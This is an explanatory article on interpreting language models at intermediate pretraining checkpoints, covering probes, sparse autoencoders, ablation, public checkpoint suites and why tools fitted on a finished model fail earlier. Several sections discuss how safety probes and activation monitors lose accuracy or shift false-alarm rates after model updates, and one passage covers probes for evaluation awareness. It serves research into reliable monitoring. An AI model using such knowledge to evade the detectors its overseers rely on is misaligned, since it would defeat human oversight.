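# Interpreting language models during pretraining: how probing and detection change

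## What is being interpreted: checkpoints, activations and probes

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies the numbers a neural network computes between input and output, and the information those numbers carry. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that most interpretability research treats a trained model as static, although every model is the product of a learning process. A smaller body of work applies the same methods to copies of a language model saved during training, to learn how internal structure forms and whether a tool built for the finished model would have worked earlier.

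### Pretraining and checkpoints

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, the model receives text from a large corpus and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that might come next. (Some older models instead fill in tokens that the trainers have masked.) The penalty at each position, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. For example, if the text is "the keys to the cabinet are" and the model gave "are" a probability of 0.2, the loss there is about 1.6; at a probability of 0.9 it would be about 0.1. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average loss over a batch of text. Each adjustment is a training step. Nobody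 labels the grammar or the facts in the corpus, so the model learns whatever it represents about them through lowering the loss.

A checkpoint is a copy of all the model's weights at a given training step. It is a complete, working model, so a researcher can load it, feed it any text and record its activations. Two checkpoints from one run share an architecture and differ only in their weights, so a researcher can run the same sentences through both. The final checkpoint of pretraining is the base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained as an assistant.

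### Layers and the residual stream

Most of the models in this literature are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, made up of several attention heads, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. For every token the model maintains a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token, and each layer reads it and adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the update at layer ℓ as

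hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where h′ₗ is the vector after the attention module has added its part. Applied from the bottom of the stack upwards, the equation makes the vector at any layer equal to the original embedding plus the sum of everything that earlier components have written.

The vector hₗ for one token is an activation, or hidden state. In the Pythia models, described below, it has 512 entries in the smallest model (6 layers) and 5,120 in the largest (36 layers). The architecture does not single out individual entries of the residual stream, so a piece of information may lie along any direction in the space, not only in a single entry.

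### Tools for reading activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression fitted on activations. Its formula is

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the activation, W and b are the numbers that the fitting procedure chooses, and g turns the result into a prediction. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a certain layer carries the grammatical number of a noun. The researcher runs some thousands of sentences through the model, stores that layer's activation at each noun, labels each one singular or plural, and fits the probe to predict the label. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three will do for an illustration. Let the fitted weights be (1, 0, 2) with b = −1, and let a new noun have the activation (2, −1, 0.5). The score is 2 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 2, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.88 that the noun is plural.

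If the probe does well on sentences left out of the fitting, this shows only that the property is decodable from that layer. As Barez and colleagues stress, activations can hold leftover information that no later computation uses, and a probe may succeed by detecting something correlated with its target, such as word frequency when the target is part of speech. A poor score is also ambiguous, because the information may be absent or present in a form too complicated for a linear formula.

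Probes need labels, so they find only what researchers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns without labels. Its encoder converts an activation h into a longer list of numbers z, often two to sixteen times as long, and its decoder D rebuilds h from z. The standard training objective is to minimise ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, the second pushes most entries of z to zero, and λ sets the strength of that push. Training produces a dictionary in which each entry stands for one direction, called a feature, and only a few entries are active on any token. Researchers then read the passages on which an entry is active and try to name the pattern. These names are hypotheses, and part of the dictionary may be useless. Barez and colleagues report that 10 to 50 per cent of the entries in a badly tuned autoencoder almost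 never activate.

In ablation, the researcher removes a feature or a component and measures how the model's output changes. To remove a probe's direction w from an activation h, the researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along w, which gives h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w. In the example above, this turns (2, −1, 0.5) into (1.4, −1, −0.7), whose product with (1, 0, 2) is zero, so the probe can no longer tell this noun from any other. If the model then starts choosing the wrong verb forms, it was relying on something in that direction. If nothing changes, that is only weak evidence that the model wasn't relying on the direction, since it may hold the same information elsewhere.

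Detectors score inputs for some property, such as deception, and their performance is usually summarized by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three positive cases score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two negative cases score 0.5 and 0.1, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it doesn't show where to set an alarm threshold. A detector could keep a high AUROC from one checkpoint to the next while all its scores shifted, making the old threshold useless.

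### The public checkpoint series

Research on pretraining depends on developers publishing intermediate checkpoints, and for years few did so at useful intervals. Much of the later work uses *Pythia*, a suite of models from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), who introduced it, reported that it has 154 checkpoints available for every model in the suite, compared with one for GPT-2, two for OPT, eight for BLOOM and 30 for GPT-Neo.

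The suite covers eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public English corpus, and once on a version of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. All models trained on the same version saw the same data in the same order, and a published tool reconstructs the exact contents of every batch. The 154 checkpoints are the untrained model at step 0, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on by doubling up to 512, then every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. A model has therefore seen about 1.1 billion tokens by step 512, 2.1 billion by step 1,000 and 300 billion by the last step.

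That is a short run by later standards. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, were trained on more than ten times as much text. According to Ai2's *OLMo* code repository, the OLMo 2 models have 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, with checkpoints available at least every 1,000 steps. For the three smaller models, the repository also gives the final step and token counts of the main pretraining phase, from which the tokens per step can be calculated.

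| Model | Tokens per step | Tokens at step 1,000 | Last step | Tokens at last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 2.1 million | 2.1 billion | 143,000 | 0.3 trillion |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2.1 million | 2.1 billion | 1,907,359 | 4.0 trillion |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.2 million | 4.2 billion | 928,646 | 3.9 trillion |
| OLMo 2 13B | 8.4 million | 8.4 billion | 596,057 | 5.0 trillion |

A step number means little without the model's name. By step 1,000, the 13B model had trained on four times as much text as the 1B model. Token counts are safer for comparisons but still imperfect, because models of different sizes can make different progress on the same amount of text.

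LLM360's Amber, a model with 7 billion parameters, is a third source. LLM360 numbers its checkpoints in the order they were saved. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), which used six of them, reports that checkpoint 40 corresponds to 0.12 trillion tokens and checkpoint 410 to 1.3 trillion, so consecutive checkpoints are roughly 3 billion tokens apart. The newest series is Olmicro, which Ai2 released on 30 November 2026. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes it as a controlled suite like Pythia, with five base models from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. A Japanese news report, *Ai2 の Olmicro* (oaoage, 2026), counts 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Four out of five of Olmicro's layers use a recurrent mechanism instead of full attention, so findings from ordinary transformers may not carry over to it unchanged.

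### Why the early checkpoints matter

Much of the change in a model happens very early in training. *Basic facts about language models during training*, a study by the AI safety company Conjecture, tracked the weights and activations of Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The values in the residual stream started with the roughly Gaussian distribution that random initial weights produce. Within the first few thousand steps, at every size, the distribution became sharply peaked with extreme outliers. The distribution of the MLP weights changed shape about as fast, while some of the attention weights took until about step 20,000. These summary statistics don't show what any direction represents. The study also used only the evenly spaced checkpoints, one every thousand steps, so a change that took three thousand steps was captured at only three or four points.

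Logarithmic spacing, in which each checkpoint comes at a fixed multiple of the previous one, concentrates measurements early in training, when the model changes most. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) is a typical case, with ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B spaced logarithmically from 1 billion to about 4 trillion tokens. Each checkpoint has seen about two and a half times as much text as the one before. With even spacing, the second checkpoint would have come at about 445 billion tokens, more than Pythia saw in its entire training.

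Researchers can study only the checkpoints that were saved. The first one available for OLMo 2 7B comes after 1 billion tokens, by which point Pythia has nine checkpoints of partly trained models. Ai2 later filled a similar gap for the 1B model with *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, a rerun from the original starting weights, saved every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps, or about the first 2 per cent of the full run. Large training runs are not perfectly repeatable, and Ai2 warns that the new checkpoints are not identical to the old ones. Researchers can check how far the two sets differ only at the steps they share, which are 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000.

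### The size of the models studied

Nearly all public evidence about interpretability during pretraining comes from models of about 12 billion parameters or fewer, the size of the largest Pythia model. Checkpoints also exist for larger models, including OLMo 2 13B and 32B. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) announces the release of all intermediate checkpoints at 7 and 32 billion parameters, from a pretraining run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It also names two fully open models with 70 billion parameters, Apertus and K2-V2. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and a handful of checkpoints. Individual studies may have used some of these larger checkpoints, but the checkpoints have not shaped the field's findings so far.

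The amount of computation required is a likely reason. Probing for a single property at every layer of every checkpoint of Pythia 12B takes 5,544 probes. Each probe takes little computation to train, but the model must process the whole set of sentences again at every checkpoint, and a sparse autoencoder needs far more activations than a probe does. It is unknown whether the patterns found at this scale hold in the much larger models that companies deploy, because those companies do not publish their checkpoints.

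### Three questions and three practices

Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to study what the finished model represents, when a given representation arose, and whether a tool fitted at one checkpoint works at another. The answers to these questions are largely independent. For example, the last checkpoint is enough to determine what the finished model represents, but not when those representations arose.

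To date when a representation emerges, researchers need the whole series of checkpoints and a rule for identifying the onset. A common rule sets a threshold, such as 80 per cent probe accuracy, and treats the first checkpoint above it as the onset. The date is only as precise as the gap between checkpoints, and it changes with the threshold. Later in training the measure may saturate, staying near its ceiling even if the model is still changing.

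The toy probe above shows why a tool can fail at a checkpoint where the information is present. Suppose the same plural noun has the activation (−1, 2, 0.5) at an earlier checkpoint. The probe's existing weights give a score of −1 and a probability of 0.27 that the noun is plural, so the probe classifies it as singular. Yet a new probe fitted on that checkpoint's activations might separate singular from plural without error.

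Many studies train a new probe or dictionary at each checkpoint. This suits questions about when information becomes detectable, because each probe is fitted to its own checkpoint, but it doesn't show whether two successful probes have found the same direction. Other studies train one tool on activations from several checkpoints together. Crosscoders, for example, are sparse autoencoders with a dictionary shared across checkpoints. This makes it possible to track a feature from one checkpoint to the next, but the same dictionary has to suit very different stages of the model.

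The remaining practice is to fit a tool once and use it unchanged on other checkpoints. A safety team would do this if it built a detector on one checkpoint and used it for the rest of training. Barez and colleagues report that probes and sparse autoencoders degrade when reused this way, because different checkpoints may arrange the same information along different directions. A low score from a reused tool can therefore mean that the information is missing or that it lies along a different direction. The simplest way to find out is to refit a probe at that checkpoint and compare the scores.

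## Why a result from the finished model may fail on an earlier checkpoint

Comparing a reused probe with a refitted one doesn't explain every failure. A probe's threshold can be wrong for an earlier checkpoint even if its direction still works. A claim about how the model uses some information can also be false at a checkpoint where every probe detects that information.

A result about a finished model needs rechecking on an earlier checkpoint because it may not hold there. The result concerns particular things inside the model, such as a direction in one layer, an attention head or a dictionary entry. Training changes the weights at every step, so the same sentence produces different activations at an earlier checkpoint. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the next token, so it does not directly penalize moving information from one direction to another.

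Ignoring the rescaling inside each layer, a researcher could rotate every vector in the residual stream and adjust the weights that read from and write to the stream so that the model's outputs stay exactly the same. A probe fitted on the original model would generally fail on the rotated copy.

A result from the finished model does not automatically carry over to an earlier checkpoint, but it may still hold there. Each checkpoint develops from the one before through many small adjustments. Once later layers depend on a direction, moving it raises the loss unless those layers change too, so training puts some pressure on directions to stay where they are. How far they move in practice has to be measured.

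Barez and colleagues describe the difficulty as a correspondence problem, because a feature found at one checkpoint has no automatic counterpart at another. For example, entry 500 in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder trained on the checkpoint from step 10,000 has no relation to entry 500 in one trained on the checkpoint from step 20,000. A researcher has to match entries by their directions or by the passages on which they are active. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that autoencoders that start from different random weights can learn different features even from the same model. If a feature has no match in the second dictionary, it may therefore still be present in the second checkpoint.

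### A worked example

Suppose a researcher fits a probe on the finished model to separate plural from singular nouns, which are equally common. Along a unit direction w, the activations for plural nouns average +2 and those for singular nouns average −2, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. The probe projects each activation onto w and classifies the noun as plural if the result is above 0. It classifies a plural noun correctly when the noise along w is above −2, which has probability Φ(2) = 0.977, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. The same holds for singular nouns, so the accuracy is 97.7 per cent.

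Suppose that at an earlier checkpoint the two classes are just as far apart, but along a direction at an angle θ to w. Projecting onto w shrinks the class averages to ±2 cos θ, while the noise along w keeps its standard deviation of 1. The old probe's accuracy becomes Φ(2 cos θ). For Gaussian classes, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations, as Tsatsos (2026) derives in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Here d′ is 4 cos θ. At 60 degrees cos θ is 0.5, and accuracy falls to Φ(1), or 84.1 per cent. At 90 degrees cos θ is 0, and accuracy falls to chance, or 50 per cent.

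If every activation instead moves by 2 along w, the class averages become 4 and 0. The probe now gets almost every plural noun right and half of the singular nouns wrong, so accuracy drops to 75 per cent. The AUROC doesn't change because the scores stay in the same order. Moving the threshold from 0 to 2 restores the original accuracy.

| Earlier checkpoint | Old probe: accuracy | Old probe: AUROC | Old probe, best threshold | Refitted probe |
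|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as finished model | 97.7% | 0.998 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Direction differs by 30° | 95.8% | 0.993 | 95.8% | 97.7% |
| Direction differs by 60° | 84.1% | 0.921 | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| Direction differs by 90° | 50.0% | 0.500 | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| All activations shifted by 2 | 75.0% | 0.998 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| No difference between classes | 50.0% | 0.500 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

If the direction that encodes a distinction has turned 90 degrees, the old probe gives the same result as it would if the distinction were missing. None of the columns can show whether the model uses the information or whether the structure that carries it will last.

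### The concept is absent

A model early in training may not yet have learned the distinction that a tool detects. In that case, probes refitted on that checkpoint also fail at every layer. A non-linear probe is a sensible second check of whether the distinction is absent.

It is hard to show that a checkpoint lacks a representation when the method for finding it needs a competent model. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for directions that correspond to character traits at 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. At each checkpoint, they gave the model descriptions of a character with the trait and of one with the opposite trait, and had it write continuations. They discarded continuations that a judge model rated as incoherent or out of character, then subtracted the average activation for one character from the average for the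 other to get a persona vector. They tested the vector by adding it to the model's activations and checking whether the generated text changed.

At 4.2 billion tokens, the continuations were incoherent. At 8.4 billion, those for the trait "evil" made sense but did not express it. The first usable vector for evil came at 12.6 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the run, and adding it raised the judge's score for evil by about 10 points out of 100. The first usable vector for humour came at 21 billion tokens and had no reliable effect. Either direction could have existed earlier, because this method can't find a direction until the model writes well enough. A probe fitted on labelled sentences written by people would not have this limitation.

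The opposite mistake is to count a concept as present because a probe beats chance. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) had OLMo 3 models process nine numbered sentences, and altered the activations at one sentence by adding a vector four times as long as a typical activation. They then used a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the activation at the last token of the prompt. On the untrained 32-billion-parameter model (step 0), the probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for guessing and 11.3 per cent with shuffled labels.

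Attention evidently passes along some information about earlier tokens even when its weights are random. The baseline for an early checkpoint should therefore include both the guessing rate and a probe refitted on the untrained model. The same caution applies to dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders produced plausible-looking features from networks with random weights.

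### The concept lies along another direction

A probe fitted on the finished model can fail on an earlier checkpoint because the two models represent the same information along different directions. This is the case when a probe refitted on the checkpoint succeeds and points in a clearly different direction from the original. Refitting solves the problem but requires labels and new activations from the checkpoint.

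The best-documented cases come from finished models that are trained further. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted safety probes on two chat models, then fine-tuned the models and reused the probes unchanged. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the fine-tuning method, but in only about 2 per cent of cases when Duan stored the weights at lower precision instead of fine-tuning. Probes retrained on the fine-tuned models recovered most of the loss, so the signal was mostly still present, but along a different direction.

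The change over pretraining is much larger. In OLMo 3 7B, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the earliest persona vectors and those at the end of pretraining, and most of the change happened early. A cosine of 0.3 is an angle of about 73 degrees, at which the old probe in the worked example would be 73 per cent accurate. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) uses cosine similarity to compare neighbouring checkpoints and treats an abrupt change as a possible sign that a direction is starting to work for steering the model.

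But the angle alone is a poor guide to whether a probe will work. Tsatsos took probes for harmful requests from four base models and applied them to versions of those models that developers had trained further. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUROC on the main test set changed by no more than 0.027.

This can happen when a direction gains a new component without losing the old one. In the worked example, suppose the class averages move from ±(2, 0) to ±(2, 2), where the first coordinate lies along w. The direction between the classes turns by 45 degrees, but the average scores along w stay the same and the old probe is still 97.7 per cent accurate. A refitted probe would reach 99.8 per cent because the classes are now further apart.

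Cosines also depend on how the coordinates are scaled, because a few coordinates of the residual stream have very large values and can dominate the result. For one of the model families, Tsatsos got raw cosines from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts used, and so divided every coordinate by its standard deviation before comparing directions. Conjecture found that outliers appear early in training in Pythia's residual stream, so a raw cosine between an early and a late checkpoint may partly measure the arrival of those outliers.

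### The threshold no longer fits

When AUROC stays high but the rate of false alarms or missed cases changes, the threshold is out of date. Moving the threshold fixes this without a full refit. If the aim is a fixed rate of false alarms, the researcher can choose the new threshold using only examples without the property.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect in released models. They set a threshold so that a probe flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a publicly available successor. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. In the worked example, a shift of only 1.3 along w would raise the false-alarm rate from 1 to about 15 per cent. Resetting the threshold on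 harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report this repair.

A change of scale can reduce a probe's accuracy as much as a shift can. Suppose the classes average 8 and 12 along the probe's direction, with the threshold at 10. If all activations at an earlier checkpoint are half as large, the averages are 4 and 6, and the probe assigns nearly everything to the lower class, even though its AUROC is still 0.998.

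Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the average length of OLMo 3's activation vectors varies widely between pretraining checkpoints, most of all early in training. They therefore set the strength of their persona vectors as a fraction of that length. A detector with a fixed threshold would need a similar correction.

### The model uses the information differently

Some results describe how the model uses information, such as that a certain head carries the noun's number to the verb, or that a certain direction drives the model's answer. Such a claim can be false at an earlier checkpoint even when probes succeed there, because a different component performs that function or no component does yet. Refitting the probe doesn't help, since it already works. The researcher has to repeat the ablation at the earlier checkpoint and see whether the behaviour changes in the same way.

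In the experiment with nine sentences, a probe detected information early in training that the model could not yet report. Rubin and colleagues also asked the 32-billion-parameter model itself which sentence they had altered. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe identified the sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. In the released base model, trillions of tokens later, the probe's accuracy was 99.1 per cent and the model's was 89.6 per cent. Anyone who tracked only the probe would have concluded that almost nothing had changed between the two checkpoints.

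The numbers depend heavily on the set-up, which Rubin and colleagues chose after trying many others. When they altered layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released base model was right only 37.7 per cent of the time. They also did not test whether the model's answers rely on the direction that the probe uses. So the experiment shows that information can be decodable long before the model shows the matching behaviour, but not what the model later learned to do with that information.

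Later training can have a similar effect. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether models could judge the truth of statements containing a negation. Probes recovered the truth almost perfectly from every base model and every post-trained version, but several base models gave answers that did not reflect it. Post-training corrected those answers. On another task, distinguishing human-written from AI-written German texts, post-training on average made the models' answers less sensitive to the difference, although probes could still detect it.

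Conversely, a model's behaviour can stay the same while the components that produce it change. Barez and colleagues cite work by Tigges and colleagues on circuits whose components change while the algorithm stays the same.

### The structure is temporary or left over

Early in training, a language model's predictions follow the frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs, then of triples, according to studies that Biderman and colleagues review. The structure that supports these crude predictions may later disappear, or it may remain but have little or no effect on what the model predicts.

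A dictionary trained on the finished model has no entry for a structure that disappeared earlier in training, so a researcher who applies that dictionary to an early checkpoint will overlook part of what the checkpoint computes. Barez and colleagues describe a clear case in small transformers trained on artificial sequences. The models first learned to solve a task from examples in the prompt, then lost that ability and relied on answers stored in their weights. The training loss kept falling throughout. Refitting the dictionary at an early checkpoint can recover such a structure if the researcher saved a checkpoint from when the structure was present.

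The finished model may contain a structure left over from earlier in training, and a researcher may credit it with a function it no longer has, as happened with neurons that respond to a single class of input. Refitting the tool does not help, because the tool describes the structure correctly and only the explanation is wrong. Ablating the structure at a series of checkpoints can reveal the mistake by showing an effect that is large early on and later shrinks. A single ablation at the end of training cannot show that decline.

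### The argument from development

Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) criticises the field's habit of explaining a network from its final state alone, much as naturalists before Darwin explained animals. In her opening example, Europeans once thought that a bird raising a cuckoo's chick was a generous host, and they recognised it as a victim only when they had an account of how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved. Saphra argues that without knowing how a network developed, it is "difficult to distinguish a pleasing story from a useful analysis".

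If removing a structure changes a model's output, that is evidence that the model was using it, whatever the structure's history. Saphra argues that such evidence is limited because researchers can make only certain interventions and usually check only the behaviours they had in mind. An intervention may also push the network into a state that never occurred in training, where erratic output is weak evidence of how the network normally operates. Both points limit what ablation can establish without making it worthless, and they apply equally to ablations at early checkpoints.

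Saphra's most detailed case for looking at training concerns syntax. In some language models, words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure have similar activations. This could be because the model groups words by grammar, or because grammatical neighbours, such as "football" and "match", often occur together. The final checkpoint is consistent with both explanations. Saphra argues that evidence from training favours the first, because models begin with local patterns and learn longer dependencies more easily when they can build them out of short, familiar phrases.

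Barez and colleagues summarise her position as the claim that a model's internals can be fully understood only in light of their development. Her essay is milder. She grants that some claims need no history, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property or that some information remains accessible. She also accepts that causal claims, including those based on observing training, need interventions. She recommends repeating any analysis of a final checkpoint on several earlier ones and asking whether the explanation still makes sense.

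*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper by Pythia's lead author, Biderman, with Saphra and others, argues that researchers should find out why training produces unwanted behaviour instead of relying on fine-tuning and filters to correct it afterwards. They want a theory good enough to predict a property of a model before training ends, then to change a run that is going wrong, and eventually to design training that produces the desired property. They cite memorisation as evidence that checkpoints contain useful information, because partly trained copies of a model are better predictors of what it will memorise than smaller, fully trained models are.

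The paper's most practical point for interpretability is that claims should be worded in terms of mechanisms rather than individual neurons. If the neurons in a mechanism keep changing while the mechanism survives, a statement about neuron 347 in layer 8 describes a detail of one checkpoint, while a statement about the mechanism is more likely to hold at others.

The paper answers four opposing views:

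- Engineering is sufficient, because large experiments, benchmarks and later corrections keep improving models. Biderman and colleagues accept the success but reply that such fixes do not reliably carry over to the next scale.
- Networks are too complex, or training too random, for useful theory. They point to scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and the computation spent on it, and to sciences such as thermodynamics that describe random processes statistically.
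- AI systems can do the research, and people need not understand the results. They reply that this would produce new models faster while leaving the ways those models fail unexplained.
- Safety work cannot wait for theory. They agree that short-term measures are often necessary and want to add to them.

The appeal to scaling laws is convincing for average loss but much less so for model internals. Predicting one average is far easier than predicting when a model will form a given feature, and Biderman and colleagues themselves describe the extension to capabilities and safety as unsolved. In their reply on safety, they also make the stronger claim that recurring failures such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) result directly from fixing problems afterwards. This is plausible, but establishing it would require training models with a better understanding of training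 dynamics and showing that they fail less often. The paper names two studies as early examples of more robust methods.

### When the finished model is enough

An auditor deciding whether a company may release a model can often ignore its earlier checkpoints. The auditor needs to know whether a detector works on that model and whether removing a certain direction changes what the model does, and can test both on the final checkpoint. Biderman and colleagues concede that explaining a finished model's output is useful for product assurance and compliance. Earlier checkpoints become necessary when the claim is about how an ability arose. Ablating a component of the final model can show that the ability now depends on it, but not that the ability arose because the component formed.

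There is also evidence that some directions settle early, which would make old tools more reusable than the general argument implies. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions for whether a prompt looks like a test. The cosine between directions from any two of three post-trained stages of Olmo models was at least 0.998. The base model's direction was less similar to these, with cosines of 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion.

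*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) followed six directions for moral concepts through 37 early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B. The average cosine between pairs of directions rose from about 0 to about 0.3 within the first few thousand steps, then slowly fell to near its value in the fully trained model. This is good evidence that the arrangement of the six concepts relative to each other forms early. It is weaker evidence that a probe would transfer between checkpoints, because rotating all six directions together would leave their cosines unchanged but make a probe trained on an earlier checkpoint fail.

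The persona vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted in the first 100 billion tokens of pretraining offer more direct support, because they could still steer the final, post-trained model despite their low similarity to the final directions. But steering requires a less accurate direction than detection does. A vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the right direction still pushes activations partly the right way, and lengthening the vector strengthens the push. A probe along the same vector picks up only 0.3 of the separation between the classes, and lengthening it increases the signal and the noise by the same factor.

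## Probes refitted at every checkpoint: the order in which information appears

Refitting a probe at every checkpoint avoids the problem of directions that move between checkpoints. Researchers have used this method on transformers since at least 2020, and they most often conclude that language models learn syntax before facts and reasoning.

### How a refitting study works

The researcher runs the same labelled sentences through every checkpoint and fits a new probe to each layer's activations, always with the same settings. The researcher then plots each probe's score on the test sentences against the training step. Only the activations differ from one point to the next, so the resulting curve tracks changes in the model.

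The number of probes grows quickly when they are refitted at every checkpoint. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 properties through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models with a combined 40 layers. For each property, checkpoint and layer, they fitted three probes on the real labels and three on a control, which makes 54,720 probes.

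Researchers also differ in which layers they probe. Some read a single fixed layer, while others let the probe learn a weighted average of all layers. To date when a property appears, researchers commonly find when its score reaches a set share of its best value, such as 97 per cent. Wang and colleagues instead look for the point where the score rises fastest against the logarithm of training time.

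The order in which properties appear can depend on the rule used to date them. The common rule picks the first checkpoint at which a probe reaches 97 per cent of its best score. If a probe scores 90 on the untrained network and peaks at 92, the threshold is 89.2, so the rule dates the property to step 0. A property whose probe also peaks at 92 but starts at 20 gets a later date. The rule therefore favours properties that a probe can already predict well from the untrained network.

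### Untrained networks and control tasks

Probes can score high at step 0, before the model has been trained. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) reports F1 scores above 60 per cent for probes fitted on untrained BERT models, both for parts of speech and for coreference (finding expressions that refer to the same thing). F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found. An untrained network still gives each word its own random but constant embedding, so the probe can memorise that "cabinet" is usually a noun. Without the step-0 score as a baseline, a reader would credit the model with what the probe learned from the labels.

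Control tasks measure the memorising directly. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word one random part-of-speech tag, drawn from the 45 real tags in their usual proportions. "Cabinet" might become a preposition in every sentence where it occurs. Nothing in the language predicts such a label, so a probe can get it right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They then defined

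selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

They tested this on ELMo, a recurrent language model that predates BERT, and on an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. The table gives their results for part-of-speech tagging with a linear probe and with an MLP probe.

| Activations read | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | MLP: accuracy | MLP: selectivity |
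|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is hardly more accurate than one on the untrained network, but its selectivity is 10.8 points higher because words are harder to identify in that layer and the probe has to rely on something other than word identity. The MLP probe is slightly more accurate than the linear probe everywhere, but it can memorise nearly any labelling, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what the activations encode. Checkpoint studies have mostly used linear probes for this reason. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried MLP probes in a pilot for *Probing Across Time*, and some scored almost as high on an untrained model as they ever did, which left almost no learning curve to plot.

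Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, whereas real text uses it as both a noun and a verb, so the best way to solve the control task is simply to memorise each word's label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that extracts labels through prompts scored 74.5 per cent on a control task, which made it look like the least selective method compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

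A control can even be easier than the real task. Wang and colleagues probed Pythia for the length of the grammatical link between a word and the word it depends on, and for the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Selectivity was below zero for both at every checkpoint, because the control requires only word identity, which is easy to read from the residual stream, while these properties depend on the rest of the sentence. Selectivity still rose steadily during training. Its level is therefore a poor basis for comparing tasks, but its change within one task is still informative.

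*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) calls decodable information "emergent" only if it can be decoded better from the trained model than from a random network with the same architecture.

### Masked models, 2020 to 2023

The early checkpoint studies used masked models, which predict a missing word from the text on both sides of it. In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) trained ALBERT, a compact model whose layers share one set of weights, for a million steps. They fitted linear probes on layer 8 for parts of speech, phrase types, coreference and semantic roles (who did what to whom). The four probes' scores followed similar curves, and Chiang and colleagues concluded that syntax and semantics develop together. The two syntactic scores rose very fast over the first 100,000 steps and then stopped improving. The score for semantic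 roles peaked near step 150,000 and then fell slightly.

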